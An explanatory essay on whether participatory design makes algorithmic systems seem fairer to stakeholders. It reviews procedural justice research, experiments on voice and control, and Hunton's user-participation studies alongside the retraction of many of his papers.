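# Does participatory design make algorithmic systems seem fairer, and when does it fail to?

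## What participatory design is and how perceived fairness is measured

Participatory design means designing a system with the people who will use it or be affected by it, and giving them some influence over the result. These people are the system's stakeholders, a term that also covers whoever runs it. The practice began with workplace computers in Scandinavia in the 1970s, and designers have since applied it to algorithms that rank job applicants, allocate resources or schedule work. People often claim that an algorithm will seem fairer to those who helped design it. Tests of that claim need to account for how much influence participants had and what they mean when they call a system fair.

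Co-design is a form of participatory design in which stakeholders and designers work out features, rules or measures together, usually in workshops. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) notes that co-design tends to focus on a particular product and to drop the political aim of older participatory design, which was to challenge the power that designers and managers hold over everyone else.

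### From the shop floor to algorithms

That political aim came from trade unions. In the early 1970s (1971–73, according to a history from Bauhaus Dessau), the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union worked with the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard on how new technology would affect its members' jobs. A Swedish project called DEMOS ran from 1975 to 1979, and another, UTOPIA, began in 1980. New labour laws helped. *Scandinavian Design*, Pelle Ehn's first-hand account of DEMOS and UTOPIA, describes a Swedish act of 1977 that required employers to negotiate with the local union before making major changes in production, though employers still had the last word if the talks failed. Ehn and the other researchers assumed that workers and managers wanted different things, and they openly sided with the workers.

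UTOPIA's designers worked with graphics workers in the newspaper trade. According to *Bringing Design to Software*, the workers acted out scenarios with crude mock-ups to get a feel for what the job might be like with the new equipment.

Ehn argues for participatory design because workers have a right to a say in how their work is organised, and because skilled users help to produce better systems. Neither reason is about perceived fairness. Delgado and colleagues similarly distinguish normative reasons for participation (it is the right thing to do) from instrumental ones (it gets better results, which can include more legitimacy for the designers). The claim that participation makes a system seem fairer is instrumental, and Ehn's case for democracy at work does not depend on it.

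Participatory design had mixed with other traditions by the time people applied it to algorithms, so the term may now refer to different methods. Some projects borrow from social choice theory, the mathematics of combining many people's rankings into one, and ask stakeholders to rank options that experts have drawn up. Others follow deliberation theory and bring small groups together to argue about the trade-offs.

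### Degrees of participation

Delgado and colleagues sort participation into four modes by how much stakeholders get to decide. Suppose a hospital wants software to assign its nurses to shifts.

- Consult: the hospital sends round a survey in which nurses rank free weekends, early notice and short runs of nights. The developers decide what to do with the rankings.
- Include: nurses meet to debate several sets of scheduling rules that the developers have already drafted.
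- Collaborate: nurses and developers write the candidate rules together, perhaps trying each one on last month's schedule. A manager may still pick the winner.
- Own: the nurses settle how to decide as well as what to decide. They can choose who speaks for the night staff, rewrite the rules after a bad month, or turn the software down altogether.

One project can sit at several points on this scale, so Delgado and colleagues assess each project on four dimensions: why it involves people, which decisions are open to them, who takes part, and in what form. The nurses might draw the app's screens with the designers but have no say in its objective function, the quantity that the software maximises, or they might write that function themselves. Both projects could be called co-design, but there is little reason to expect them to have the same effect on perceived fairness. Delgado and colleagues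 also do not assume that ownership is the right goal for every project.

Most published projects give stakeholders a say in the interface but not in the model. Delgado and colleagues coded 80 research papers, largely from computing conferences, that reported participatory work on an AI system. All 80 projects let stakeholders shape the user interface, but only eight allowed any input into the model, such as its features, its objective or the threshold at which it flags a case. Sixty-eight gathered preferences or values through surveys, interviews, role play and similar methods, and 57 of those engaged people just once. One of the 12 researchers the team interviewed said, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours". Some projects used stand-ins for the stakeholders, such as an education project in which teachers played the part of children.

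Critics of token participation emphasize figures like these, which also have a narrower implication for the evidence on fairness. The word "participatory" in a paper's title usually means consultation, and a study that finds no effect of consultation has not tested collaboration or ownership.

### Perceived fairness and statistical fairness

Perceived fairness is how fair people judge a system or a decision to be. Statistical fairness is a property of a system's output, which anyone with the data can calculate. A widely used measure, demographic parity, requires the same rate of favourable decisions in every group:

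P(D = 1 | group A) = P(D = 1 | group B)

D = 1 means a favourable decision. If the hospital's software grants 60 of 100 requests for a free weekend from day nurses and 30 of 50 from night nurses, it meets the condition, because it grants 60 per cent of each group's requests.

Equalised odds requires a model to have the same error rates for every group. Suppose the hospital also uses a model to predict which nurses will miss a shift. Among the nurses who would have turned up, the model must wrongly flag the same share in each group, and among those who do miss a shift, it must correctly flag the same share in each group. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of more than 20 definitions of fairness, many of which conflict.

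A system can pass one of these tests and still seem unfair to people. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to rate imaginary cancer-detection systems from 1 (most unfair) to 7 (most fair). In one question, a model trained only on patients of "Race A" was right 88 per cent of the time, and a model trained only on patients of "Race B" was right 78 per cent of the time. Respondents then rated three final systems. The first was 88 per cent accurate for both groups, the second was 83 per cent accurate for both, and the third was 88 per cent accurate for Race A and 78 per cent for Race B.

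When the separate models did equally well, or when respondents had no figures for them, people preferred equal accuracy. When the separate models differed by ten points, the system that kept the gap got the highest average rating. It rated clearly higher than equal accuracy at the midpoint, but its lead over equal accuracy at the higher level was less certain, reaching only the loose threshold of p < 0.1 in three of four comparisons. This preference is odd, since equal accuracy at the higher level would have helped one group without hurting the other. Tong and colleagues suspect that respondents anchored on the original figures. Some may not have believed that one system could reach 88 per cent accuracy for everyone.

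The respondents were mostly young and technically trained, and only 85 of the 380 who began the survey passed all the checks, so the results are weak evidence about the general public. Studies also disagree. Starke and colleagues describe an experiment on criminal risk and skin cancer risk in which demographic parity best matched most people's choices. Because the results are so mixed, no single statistical measure can replace asking people what they consider fair.

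Perceived fairness also depends on whether the decision favors the person judging it. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) told workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, that an algorithm would decide who earned a "Masters" qualification, which opens up tasks that often pay more. Each worker saw the algorithm's error rates for different demographic groups and then a personal result, pass or fail, which was assigned at random. Workers gave higher fairness ratings when error rates were similar across groups, but passing raised the ratings more.

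People who help write the rules may well write rules that suit them, and then call the system fair because they like what it gives them. A convincing test of whether participation itself makes a system seem fairer therefore has to hold constant what researchers call outcome favourability, which is how good the result is for the person judging it.

*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) shows one way to separate people's judgement of a process from whether they like its result. All 181 participants voted on proposals about work, such as a higher minimum wage, and then saw decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who had explored a display of other people's views and recorded experiences beforehand rated the process as more legitimate than those who had not, and liking the result cannot explain the difference. The experiment concerned policy votes,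 not the design of an algorithm, and it measured legitimacy (accepting that a process has the right to decide), which is closely related to perceived fairness but distinct from it. The method would still carry over to studies of perceived fairness in algorithm design.

### The kinds of perceived fairness and how researchers measure them

Psychologists who study fairness at work had split the idea into parts well before anyone applied it to algorithms. Colquitt (2012), in *Organizational Justice*, traces the history. Distributive fairness concerns who gets what. On the oldest account, people compare what they get with what they put in, and feel fairly treated when their ratio matches someone else's:

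my outcomes / my inputs = your outcomes / your inputs

That is the norm of equity. In some settings people think equal shares fairer, or shares according to need.

Procedural fairness concerns how a decision is made. People tend to find a procedure fair if they can put their case and if the procedure is consistent, unbiased, accurate, ethical and open to correction. Interpersonal fairness concerns whether those in charge treat people with respect, and informational fairness concerns whether they give honest explanations. Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, argue that statistical measures are weakest on procedure and treatment. They also suggest that people judge a system against their own picture of how it works, even if that picture is wrong. They have not yet tested this idea, but it matters for participatory design because helping to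 build a system is likely to change a person's picture of it.

A questionnaire for the hospital's nurses might separate the kinds as follows, with answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Kind of judgement | Sample statement |
|---|---|
| Overall fairness | The way this hospital assigns shifts is fair. |
| Distributive fairness | My share of night shifts is right, given my hours and experience. |
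| Procedural fairness | The scheduling rules apply to everyone in the same way. |
| Interpersonal fairness | The people who run the schedule treat me with respect. |
| Informational fairness | I have had an honest explanation of how the schedule works. |
| Outcome favourability | I like the shifts I got this month. |

Colquitt puts the correlation between distributive and procedural fairness at about 0.50 to 0.60, so either one accounts for between a quarter and a little over a third of the variation in the other. But in one study of pay rises, employees' views of the procedure better predicted their trust in a supervisor and commitment to the firm, while their views of the result better predicted their satisfaction with their pay. Participation changes the procedure, so it might affect staff's attitudes to the hospital before it affects their satisfaction with a particular week of night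 shifts.

Research on algorithms often measures fairness less carefully than this. Of the 39 studies that Starke and colleagues reviewed, seven used a single question, such as "how fair did you perceive the decision?", with five or seven possible answers. Sixteen adapted scales that psychologists had written for human decision-makers. As of 2021, Starke and colleagues could find no validated scale for algorithms that covered several kinds of fairness. They also found that some computer scientists use "procedural fairness" to mean only the choice of input data, for instance whether a model may use race. Papers that define the term differently can therefore report opposite results without contradicting each other.

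The wording of a question also affects what it measures. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) asked participants "How fair is it for job candidates that the algorithm makes recommendations?", which specifies the people to whom the algorithm should be fair. By contrast, a nurse who reads "Is the schedule fair?" may answer for herself or for the whole ward. Lima and colleagues asked separately about hiring or bail decisions in the participant's own country, because a person can approve of an algorithm and still distrust the institution that uses it.

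Many scales for procedural fairness include a question about whether people could express their views. Anyone who has just spent a day in a design workshop will say yes, so the procedural score will rise even if the workshop did not change that person's opinion of the system. A question about overall fairness avoids this problem but cannot show which kind of perceived fairness changed.

Interviews can reveal the reasons behind a rating. Starke and colleagues describe a qualitative study in which some people thought it inherently unfair for an algorithm to make an important decision from past data, while others thought algorithms were impartial by definition. Two such people might rate the same system 2 and 6, and improving its rules would not close that gap. Interviews rarely include a comparison group, so they are poor evidence of how much participation changed anyone's mind.

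### Three versions of the claim

"Participatory design makes algorithms fairer" can mean three different things.

The claim that participatory design makes a system seem fairer can mean that the participants themselves see it as fairer. To test this, a researcher has to compare people who helped with the design to similar people who did not, and ask both groups how fair the same system seems. The researcher should choose the participants at random, because people who volunteer for a design workshop probably differ from those who don't.

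The claim that participatory design makes a system seem fairer can also mean that people who took no part see the system as fairer once they learn that others did. The natural test is to describe the same system to two groups of outsiders and mention the participation to only one group.

"Fairer" can also mean that the system treats people better. Establishing that requires an audit of error rates, who works night shifts, and how often the hospital corrects mistakes, not a survey of opinions.

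A system can seem fair to the people who helped design it but not to others it affects, and either view can differ from what an audit finds. Suppose senior nurses design a schedule in which the longest-serving staff choose their holidays first. The senior nurses may think it very fair. New recruits may disagree, and an audit might find them working every Christmas. Whether participatory design makes a system *seem* fairer depends on what both groups think, not on the audit.

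## Why having a say should make a decision seem fairer

The idea that participation makes an algorithm seem fairer comes from older research on courts and workplaces. Psychologists found that people judge the same outcome to be fairer when they think the procedure was fair, and called this the fair process effect. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014) use the term more broadly, to mean that people react better to decisions, decision-makers and institutions when they think the procedure is fair. Much of the research concerns voice, the chance to express one's views before or after a decision.

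New Jersey officials came across this effect by accident in the 1980s. They had too many civil cases, so they sent car-accident claims worth up to $15,000 to compulsory arbitration, with a short, informal hearing and a verdict that neither side had to accept. Cases then took longer, and more of them ended in a hearing. MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, explains that arbitration mostly drew cases away from private settlement, which fell from 92 to 45 per cent. The reason litigants gave most often was wanting to tell their side of the story, which they rated above winning or saving money.

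Psychologists have offered two main explanations for why people want a say in decisions. Speaking up may help them get a better result, or it may show them that they matter. For participatory design, which explanation is right matters most when participants have little real influence.

### Control as a way to a better result

The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker began this research in the 1970s. In work published in 1975, they asked American students to imagine various conflicts and ways of resolving them, described without words such as "lawyer" and "judge". A strong majority thought the fairest method was the adversarial one, in which advocates for each side present evidence and a third party decides. Later studies found the same preference in European countries where judges gather the evidence themselves, so the American students were probably not just choosing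 the system they knew.

Thibaut and Walker classified procedures by how much control people have over the process and the outcome. Process control is influence over the information and rules used to make a decision. Outcome control, which they called decision control, is power over the decision itself. People who bargain with each other have both. In mediation, they give up some process control but can still refuse a deal. In an adversarial court, they give up the decision but keep control of their own case, and in an inquisitorial procedure they give up both. On Thibaut and Walker's account, people who cannot make the decision themselves value process control because it is the best remaining way to protect their interests.

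Real litigants have similar preferences. In *How litigants evaluate the characteristics of legal procedures*, 413 people with civil cases in California, Oregon and Utah said what they wanted from a procedure shortly after their cases were filed. They preferred procedures controlled by a third party, and especially liked having an attorney speak for them. They least liked procedures in which they would speak freely with the other side. People can evidently want a say without wanting to do all the talking, and some may prefer having a capable representative to taking part in a design workshop themselves.

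Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019) apply the two kinds of control to algorithms in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*. People have process control if they can choose the input data or influence the algorithm's rules, and outcome control if they can appeal or change the result. For example, nurses have process control if they decide how much weight their hospital's scheduling software gives to seniority, and outcome control if they can hand back a shift.

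Thibaut and Walker's reasoning resembles the calculation of an expected gain, though they did not write it this way:

value of a say = chance that it changes the decision × benefit if it does

Suppose a nurse thinks that speaking up has a one-in-ten chance of sparing her 20 night shifts a year. Her say is worth two night shifts a year. If managers have already settled the rules, the chance is zero and her say is worth nothing. Her say is also worth very little if she rarely works nights, because her stake, what she could gain or lose, is small.

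Lee and colleagues point out that a group has to divide control among its members, because the same process affects all of them. If 200 nurses write the rules together, each has only a small chance of changing them. By this calculation, participation should do little for any one nurse's sense of fairness, unless she also counts what colleagues with the same interests win for her.

Some field evidence suggests that control matters more than other features of a fair procedure. *Procedural Justice* (1996) examined how organisations respond to regulators. Five features, including consistency, impartiality and control, were correlated closely enough to be combined into a single measure, but only control was significantly associated with changes in compliance. Organisations complied better when their chief executives felt they had some control over enforcement. However, this is a correlation, and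 the outcome was compliance rather than perceived fairness.

### Being heard as a sign of respect

Allan Lind and Tom Tyler proposed a different explanation, the group-value account, in 1988. They argued that belonging to a group brings rewards nobody could get alone, but also means giving up control to people who might neglect or exclude you. People therefore look for signs of where they stand, and they judge from a procedure whether those in charge are neutral, are trustworthy, and regard them as full members of the group. In their account, letting someone speak and listening politely is such a sign even if the decision stays the same.

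MacCoun collects considerable evidence for this view. In a study of personal-injury litigants in three counties, the litigants' sense of being treated with dignity explained more of their satisfaction with the outcome than the length of the case or their own costs did. Procedures also affect people more when they identify with the group, feel included in it, or have a strong need to belong. These findings would be hard to explain if people valued voice only as a way to get a better result.

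The account also implies that having a say should make a decision seem fairer to people who feel they belong than to people who do not. In a survey of union members of varying ethnicities, those who thought their supervisors' procedures were fair were generally more willing to accept the supervisors' decisions. The exception was a small set of people who identified strongly with a minority group and only weakly with American society. In another study, workers cared more about fair treatment in conflicts within their own group and more about the result in conflicts with outsiders. A hospital's permanent staff might therefore take an invitation to a design workshop as recognition, while agency nurses who expect to leave in a month might judge the system only by the shifts they get.

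People's reasons also seem to change over time. Tyler, Yuen Huo and Lind reported in 1999 that people choosing a procedure beforehand wanted the one most likely to get them a good result. Once they had a result, they judged the procedure by how well they had been treated. MacCoun suspects that some of this is rationalisation, as people come to accept what they can no longer change. He also notes that people tend to overestimate how far self-interest governs them, so the reasons they give beforehand may not be the true ones. For participatory design, this means that surveys before and after launch may measure different concerns.

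### An experiment on voice without influence

The two explanations are hard to separate outside the laboratory because people who get a respectful hearing often also have some influence. Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley separated them in an experiment published in 1990, which MacCoun describes in detail. They enrolled students in a simulated job where the experimenter set the workload, and randomly assigned each one to one of three conditions.

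- No voice: the students had no chance to give an opinion about a reasonable workload.
- Voice before the decision: the experimenter described a demanding schedule as tentative and encouraged students to express their views. He then announced a final schedule closer to what they wanted.
- Voice after the decision: the experimenter announced the schedule and told students that it was final, but said he would welcome their comments. He heard them out and then repeated the original decision in "a calm and reassuring tone".

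Students who spoke before the decision gave the highest fairness ratings. Those who spoke after it gave lower ratings, but still significantly higher than students who had no voice.

Students who commented on a final decision gave higher ratings than students with no voice, even though their comments could not change it. Voice must therefore have some value apart from its influence, as the group-value account predicts. That account does not obviously explain why students who spoke before the decision gave even higher ratings. Influence probably explains at least part of that difference. *When Will Grievants Desire Voice?*, a 2000 paper on two later laboratory studies, also treats voice as working in both instrumental and non-instrumental ways.

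The experiment's results have more than one possible explanation. Students who spoke before the decision saw the experimenter make a concession, so their higher ratings may reflect the concession as much as the timing. Students who spoke after the decision also reported more control than students with no voice, although they had none. A defender of Thibaut and Walker could argue that these students rated the procedure as fairer because they felt in control. Earlier correlational work by Earley and Lind suggested that feelings of control do not explain the voice effect, but Lind and his co-authors still worried about the possibility of a mistaken sense of control, because a manager who hides that a consultation will have no effect could create one more easily than an experimenter who admits it.

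Other experiments suggest that people value being offered a say for its own sake. In *Action or opportunity*, a laboratory experiment with 100 undergraduates, having the opportunity to speak predicted fairness ratings, but actually speaking did not. *Self Appraisal 'Voice' and Perceptions of Justice* (2003) describes two studies in which people appraised their own written assignments after researchers promised them different amounts of influence over the mark. The more people appreciated having a say, the more just they tended to think the appraisal. If this carries over to design projects, an open invitation could make a system seem fairer even to nurses who never come to a workshop. A high fairness rating would also be poor evidence that anyone had influence.

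### When people see that nobody listened

Having a say can also make a decision seem less fair if people see their input ignored. Psychologists call this the frustration effect, and the idea comes from Robert Folger's research on voice and inequity, including a 1977 paper. Nurses who spend a day explaining why three night shifts in a row are unsafe, and then receive a schedule full of them, may be angrier than nurses the hospital never asked.

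Folger's later work suggests why this might happen. He argued that people are most discontented when they can easily imagine a better outcome and see little justification for the one they got. A design workshop makes better outcomes easy to imagine, since participants spend their time drawing them up. If the hospital then installs its original rules without explaining why, participants also see little justification for them.

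The students who commented on a final decision did not become frustrated, since the experimenter had told them plainly that he would not change his mind and they had no hopes to disappoint. He also listened politely. The frustration effect seems more likely when an organisation invites people to influence a decision, or lets them think they can, and then visibly disregards them. MacCoun mentions a case in which members of the Los Angeles city council openly ignored a lawyer's presentation and then ruled against the lawyer's client, the owner of a strip club. An appeal court held that citizens have a right to "courteous treatment".

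Colleagues can also affect how a person reacts to a decision. In a 1979 experiment by Folger and three co-authors, people's judgements of an allocation depended partly on what others thought of it afterwards. Participants in a design project usually go back to work with colleagues who have opinions about the result. A nurse who was content with the consultation may change her mind after a week of hearing complaints in the staff room.

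Organisations can also exploit the wish to be heard. MacCoun describes a settlement conference at which the lawyers agreed on a deal, but the claimant's lawyer feared that she would refuse it without a proper hearing. So the judge staged a hearing in an otherwise empty courtroom. He wore his robe, had her sit in the witness stand and listened to her account, and she then agreed to settle. This may have served her well, but nothing she said could have changed the terms. The social psychologist Ronald Cohen warned in 1985 that employers, whose interests conflict with their employees', could use limited participation in the same way to win loyalty. Token participation is therefore tempting for a hospital that wants its software to seem fair, but it is risky because it works only while the nurses do not mind that it is token.

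### How much the result matters

Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) reviewed 45 studies in *An integrative framework* and found that a fair procedure usually matters more to people when the result is bad. People who get what they want have less reason to ask how the decision was made. So the benefit of participation should be easiest to see among nurses with poor schedules, provided they believe the process was fair.

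Comparing the size of the two effects is harder, partly because researchers measure outcomes in two ways. They may ask people whether an outcome was favourable or whether it was fair, and a 2003 review by Linda Skitka and two colleagues found that procedures look more important in studies that measure favourability. Meta-analyses, which pool many studies, show that judgements of procedure and of outcome have separate effects. MacCoun cites a meta-analysis of 190 studies in which an apparent gap between laboratory and field results turned out to be a statistical error.

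In some field studies, procedure seems to matter more than outcome. Lind and three colleagues pooled data on litigants whose cases went to non-binding arbitration in federal courts in nine states. Accepting the award was a real decision with money at stake, not a survey answer. It was more strongly associated with how fair litigants thought the procedure was (a standardised coefficient of 0.47) than with the size of the award (0.20).

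However, the 0.47 is based on what people thought of the procedure, and they may have thought better of it because they liked the award. To isolate the effect of the procedure, researchers have to vary it. Political scientists in Sweden did so in 28 experiments, mostly with high-school students. In some, participants read about a public decision, such as a ban on religious symbols in schools. In others, the researchers gave school classes real money, an average of about $290 each, to keep for a party or donate to Doctors Without Borders. The researchers varied how the class or the public reached the decision, and compared people who got the outcome they wanted with people who didn't.

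In one of the reading experiments, 312 travellers at Gothenburg's central station learned that either a referendum or expert officials had settled the question of religious symbols. With every scale running from 0 to 1, a referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.285 and a favourable outcome raised it by 0.196. Each full unit of perceived fairness went with a rise of 0.378 in willingness to accept the decision. Adding the direct effects on acceptance (−0.011 for the referendum and 0.323 for the outcome) gives:

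total effect of a referendum = 0.285 × 0.378 − 0.011 ≈ 0.097

total effect of a favourable outcome = 0.196 × 0.378 + 0.323 ≈ 0.397

The referendum raised perceived fairness more than getting the preferred outcome did, but getting the preferred outcome raised acceptance about four times as much as the referendum did. Across the main experiments, the outcome's total effect on acceptance was about twice the procedure's. Liking the outcome also made people see the procedure as fairer in 25 of 27 experiments, so the litigants' 0.47 seems less impressive.

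These results give little reason to hope that a better procedure will reconcile people to decisions they dislike, but they are less discouraging about perceived fairness. The procedure had a significant effect on perceived fairness in 19 of the 27 experiments, and in six of those it had a larger effect than the outcome. All six compared a direct vote with a decision by experts or representatives. In the 12 experiments that changed a detail of the procedure, such as whether people could discuss the proposal first, the outcome always had the larger effect.

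The two experiments on discussion resemble consultation in a design project. When experts would make the decision, letting students discuss it first raised perceived fairness by 0.166, or about one point on the original seven-point scale, but did not measurably raise acceptance. When the students would vote anyway, discussion made no difference to perceived fairness. Having a say may therefore matter most to people who would otherwise have none. The samples were small (118 and 96 students), and the decisions were collective, so they resemble writing an algorithm's rules more than deciding one person's case.

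The evidence is mixed on whether having a say matters more when the stakes are higher. In *Do direct-democratic procedures lead to higher acceptance than political representation?*, Towfigh, Goerg and colleagues (2016) gave a German sample descriptions of political decisions on issues of differing importance. They argue that voters want direct control when their core interests are at stake, and accept decisions on lesser matters however politicians reach them. If so, participation should be more valuable when the stakes are high. But Skitka has found that a fair procedure has much less effect when people hold a strong moral view of the right answer. Participants with independent evidence that a defendant was innocent thought a conviction unfair no matter how fair the trial had been. MacCoun finds this hard to reconcile with research on trials, where both winners and losers respond to the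 fairness of the process, although they presumably feel just as strongly about the right verdict. Lind also found that people in very high-stakes arbitration judged procedures in much the same way as people with small claims.

Lind and Kees van den Bos's fairness heuristic theory offers one explanation for these differences. It holds that people want to know whether they can trust those in charge, and use whatever information they have to decide. If they do not yet know the result, or cannot tell how it compares with other people's, they rely on the procedure. In laboratory experiments, voice had less effect when people learned the outcome first or already knew whether the authority was trustworthy. A nurse in a design workshop learns about the process months before she sees a schedule. A colleague who was on leave may first learn of the new system when it assigns her a month of night shifts,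 and hearing about the workshops afterward is likely to influence her less.

### Predictions for algorithm design

These psychologists were not writing about algorithms, so the predictions below are inferences from their theories. Each compares how fair a system should seem to a participant with how fair it should seem to someone who had no say and got an equally good or bad result. "Token" means that participants can tell their views had no influence. If they wrongly believe their views had some influence, both the control account and the group-value account predict that the system will seem fairer, so a survey could not tell the two accounts apart.

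Cases where people have real influence and get a good result are the least informative, because both main accounts predict that the decision will seem fairer. The three ideas each predict something different when people have only token influence and get a bad result. Experiments on software users and on algorithms have since tested some of these combinations.

| Influence | Stake | Result | Control account | Group-value account | Frustration effect |
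|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | High | Good | Large rise | Rise | No fall |
| Real | High | Bad | Smaller rise | Larger rise | No fall |
| Real | Low | Good | Small rise | Rise | No fall |
| Real | Low | Bad | Little change | Larger rise | No fall |
| Token | High | Good | No change | Rise, if organisers are respectful | Little or no fall |
| Token | High | Bad | No change | Larger rise, if organisers are respectful | Large fall |
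| Token | Low | Good | No change | Rise, if organisers are respectful | Little or no fall |
| Token | Low | Bad | No change | Larger rise, if organisers are respectful | Small fall |

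## Older field experiments on users who helped design software

Information-systems researchers were testing user participation long before machine learning was common. Most wanted to know whether it produced better software and more satisfied users. In the 1990s James Hunton, an accounting researcher at the University of South Florida, also studied fairness. He borrowed the idea of voice from research on courts and workplaces, and reported field experiments in which employees had different amounts of say over new office software.

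These experiments come close to a proper test of the claim about participation because they deliberately vary how much influence people have, instead of comparing volunteers with everyone else. However, journals later retracted 37 of Hunton's papers because of doubts about the data. The three experiments described below are not among those papers, but they are weak evidence on their own.

### Having a say and having influence

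The largest of the three experiments, reported in *Involving Information-System Users in Defining System Requirements* (Hunton, 1996), included 726 people at 59 local newspapers who were due to get a new information system. Hunton randomly assigned them to four levels of participation in specifying what the system should do, which he called mute, voice, choice, and voice plus choice. In research on procedural fairness, choice usually means helping to make the decision.

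People judged the procedure fairer at each higher level. Their sense of control over the project, satisfaction with the outcome and measured performance also rose from mute to voice, but stayed level from voice to choice and rose again when people had both.

The middle step fits poorly with the theory that people value a say because it gives them control. Newspaper staff with a choice thought the procedure fairer than staff with only a voice did, yet they felt no more in control. Perhaps they took being trusted with a decision as a sign of respect, or perhaps the fairness questions detected smaller differences than the control questions did. In practice, the last step suggests that letting nurses pick one of three finished schedules may be a poor substitute for letting them argue about what the schedules should contain, and vice versa.

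Hunton and Beeler (1997), in *Effects of User Participation in Systems Development*, followed 516 clerical accounting workers for 19 months while their employer developed an accounting application. One group had no voice, a second had "non-instrumental" voice (they could express their views without influencing the decision), and a third had "instrumental" voice, which did give them influence. Hunton and Beeler measured changes in each group's involvement (roughly, how much the system mattered to them), attitude towards the system, and performance at work.

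Workers with influence gained most in involvement, attitude and performance. Those who had a voice but no influence gained more in involvement and attitude than those with no voice, but their performance improved no more. A simple explanation is that a clerk with influence can get rid of a feature that slows her down, whereas a clerk who is merely heard may feel better about the project but still have to use the feature.

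The groups rank in the same order as in Lind, Kanfer and Earley's laboratory experiment. This test lasted much longer, nineteen months, which gave people plenty of time to notice that nobody had acted on their suggestions. The workers with a token say still did not turn against the system, although the frustration effect might lead one to expect that they would. This is weaker evidence about fairness than it looks, because a worker can like a program and care about it while thinking that management ran the project unfairly.

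Hunton and Beeler also asked which workers wanted to take part. Workers were keener to help develop the new system if they felt more involved with the existing one, liked it more, or believed they could contribute effectively. Volunteers for such a project would therefore have started with a more favourable view of the employer's software than their colleagues had.

### Whether people expected to use the result

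Hunton and Price (1997), in *Effects of the User Participation Process and Task Meaningfulness on Key Information System Outcomes*, tested influence and a form of personal stake together. The participants were 144 professional data-entry clerks who had to use payroll software full time. They did hands-on work on a new payroll input screen and were randomly assigned both a level of say in the decisions, out of four, and an expectation about using the screen. Hunton and Price led clerks in half the conditions to expect to use it soon, and the others to expect that they probably would not. They called this difference task meaningfulness.

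More input led clerks to feel more in control and more satisfied with the outcome, judge the procedure fairer and perform better. Expecting to use the screen also raised their ratings of fairness and control, their performance and their commitment to the task.

Hunton and Price found that perceived fairness rose with both input and stake, but that does not show that input matters more to people with more at stake. Suppose clerks who do not expect to use the screen rate the procedure 3 out of 7 for fairness with no input and 4 with full input. If clerks who do expect to use it give ratings of 4 and 5, both input and stake have raised perceived fairness, but input adds one point for both groups. Input matters more to the second group only if it adds more than one point for them, for example, if they give ratings of 4 and 6. The control theory predicts this second pattern, since influence over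 a screen matters little to a clerk who will never see it again.

Hunton and Price used path analysis, which checks whether the relationships among several measures fit a proposed chain of causes. The results supported the control theory that more input makes clerks feel more in control, and that this feeling makes the procedure seem fairer. The method is weak here because the experiment randomly assigned how much input clerks had, but not how much control they felt. Clerks who thought the procedure fair for some other reason may have reported more control as a result. This possibility is worth taking seriously because fairness and control diverged in the newspaper results.

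People who expected to use a screen also had only a small stake in its design. A clerk might lose some time to a badly arranged form, but she would not lose her weekends or her job. Later studies of algorithms have looked at larger stakes.

### Can these results be trusted?

Hunton had moved from South Florida to Bentley University, in Massachusetts, when a reader wrote to an accounting journal about an implausibly large sample in his field experiment on fraud. The journal retracted the paper in November 2012, and he resigned the next month. Retraction Watch's *Accounting professor notches 30 (!) retractions after misconduct finding* (2015) describes what followed. In 2014 a university investigation concluded that Hunton had fabricated the data in two papers and might have destroyed evidence. Other journals then asked his co-authors to vouch for their own papers, but many could not because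 Hunton had gathered the data himself. Through his lawyer, he maintained that the data were valid and said that nobody could check the data from one study because the firm no longer existed. The investigators found no sign that his co-authors had known of any misconduct.

The participation experiments predate his time at Bentley, but that is only partly reassuring. *Detecting academic fraud using Benford law* (Horton, Kumar and Wood, 2020) lists the retracted papers, and nine of them date from his years at South Florida. Three of those nine came out in 1996 or 1997, the same years as the participation experiments.

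Horton and colleagues also looked for statistical traces of invention. In many natural collections of numbers, the chance that a number begins with the digit d is

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

so about 30 per cent begin with 1 and fewer than 5 per cent begin with 9. People who make numbers up tend to spread the first digits too evenly. Horton and colleagues built a model of how closely a paper of a given type should follow this rule, and found that 27 of Hunton's 37 retracted papers strayed further from it than predicted. So did 11 of the 18 unretracted papers that they checked. That sounds damning until one looks at the comparison group of papers by other people, where 235 of 573, or 41 per cent, did the same. Horton and colleagues recommend the test only as a way to raise a red flag, and it cannot clear or condemn any single experiment.

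The best remedy would be a similar experiment by somebody else. *Soliciting user-input during the development of an accounting information system* (Hunton and Gibson, 1999) reports another long field experiment, on group discussion among users, but it shares an author with the first three, so it isn't an independent check. Until such a check exists, it seems reasonable to treat Hunton's results as well-designed hypotheses. They are plausible because they agree with laboratory work on voice by unconnected researchers, but someone inventing data would also have had good reason to match the existing theory.

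### What the wider research found

Reviews that pool many studies depend less on any one researcher, but if a meta-analysis includes a bad experiment, part of that experiment's error carries over into the result. Meckfessel and Moehrle (2017), in *Self-regulation of the academic accounting literature*, point out that retractions also affect later papers that relied on the withdrawn findings.

The broadest of these reviews, Jun He and William King's *The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development* (2008), combined 82 studies and concluded that participation was "minimally-to-moderately beneficial". Participation affected users' attitudes and behaviour more than their productivity. This broadly matches Hunton and Beeler's middle group, whose feelings about the system improved while their work did not.

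He and King suggest that part of the effect on attitudes arose because academics and consultants had spent years promoting user participation. Employees who have learned that good projects consult people may approve of a project that consults them before they have seen whether it helps. He and King advise choosing the form of participation according to its purpose. An organisation that wants people to accept a system should try to get them psychologically involved, while one that wants a more productive system should ensure that developers learn what users know about the work. A workshop could involve users psychologically but teach developers little about the work, or do the reverse.

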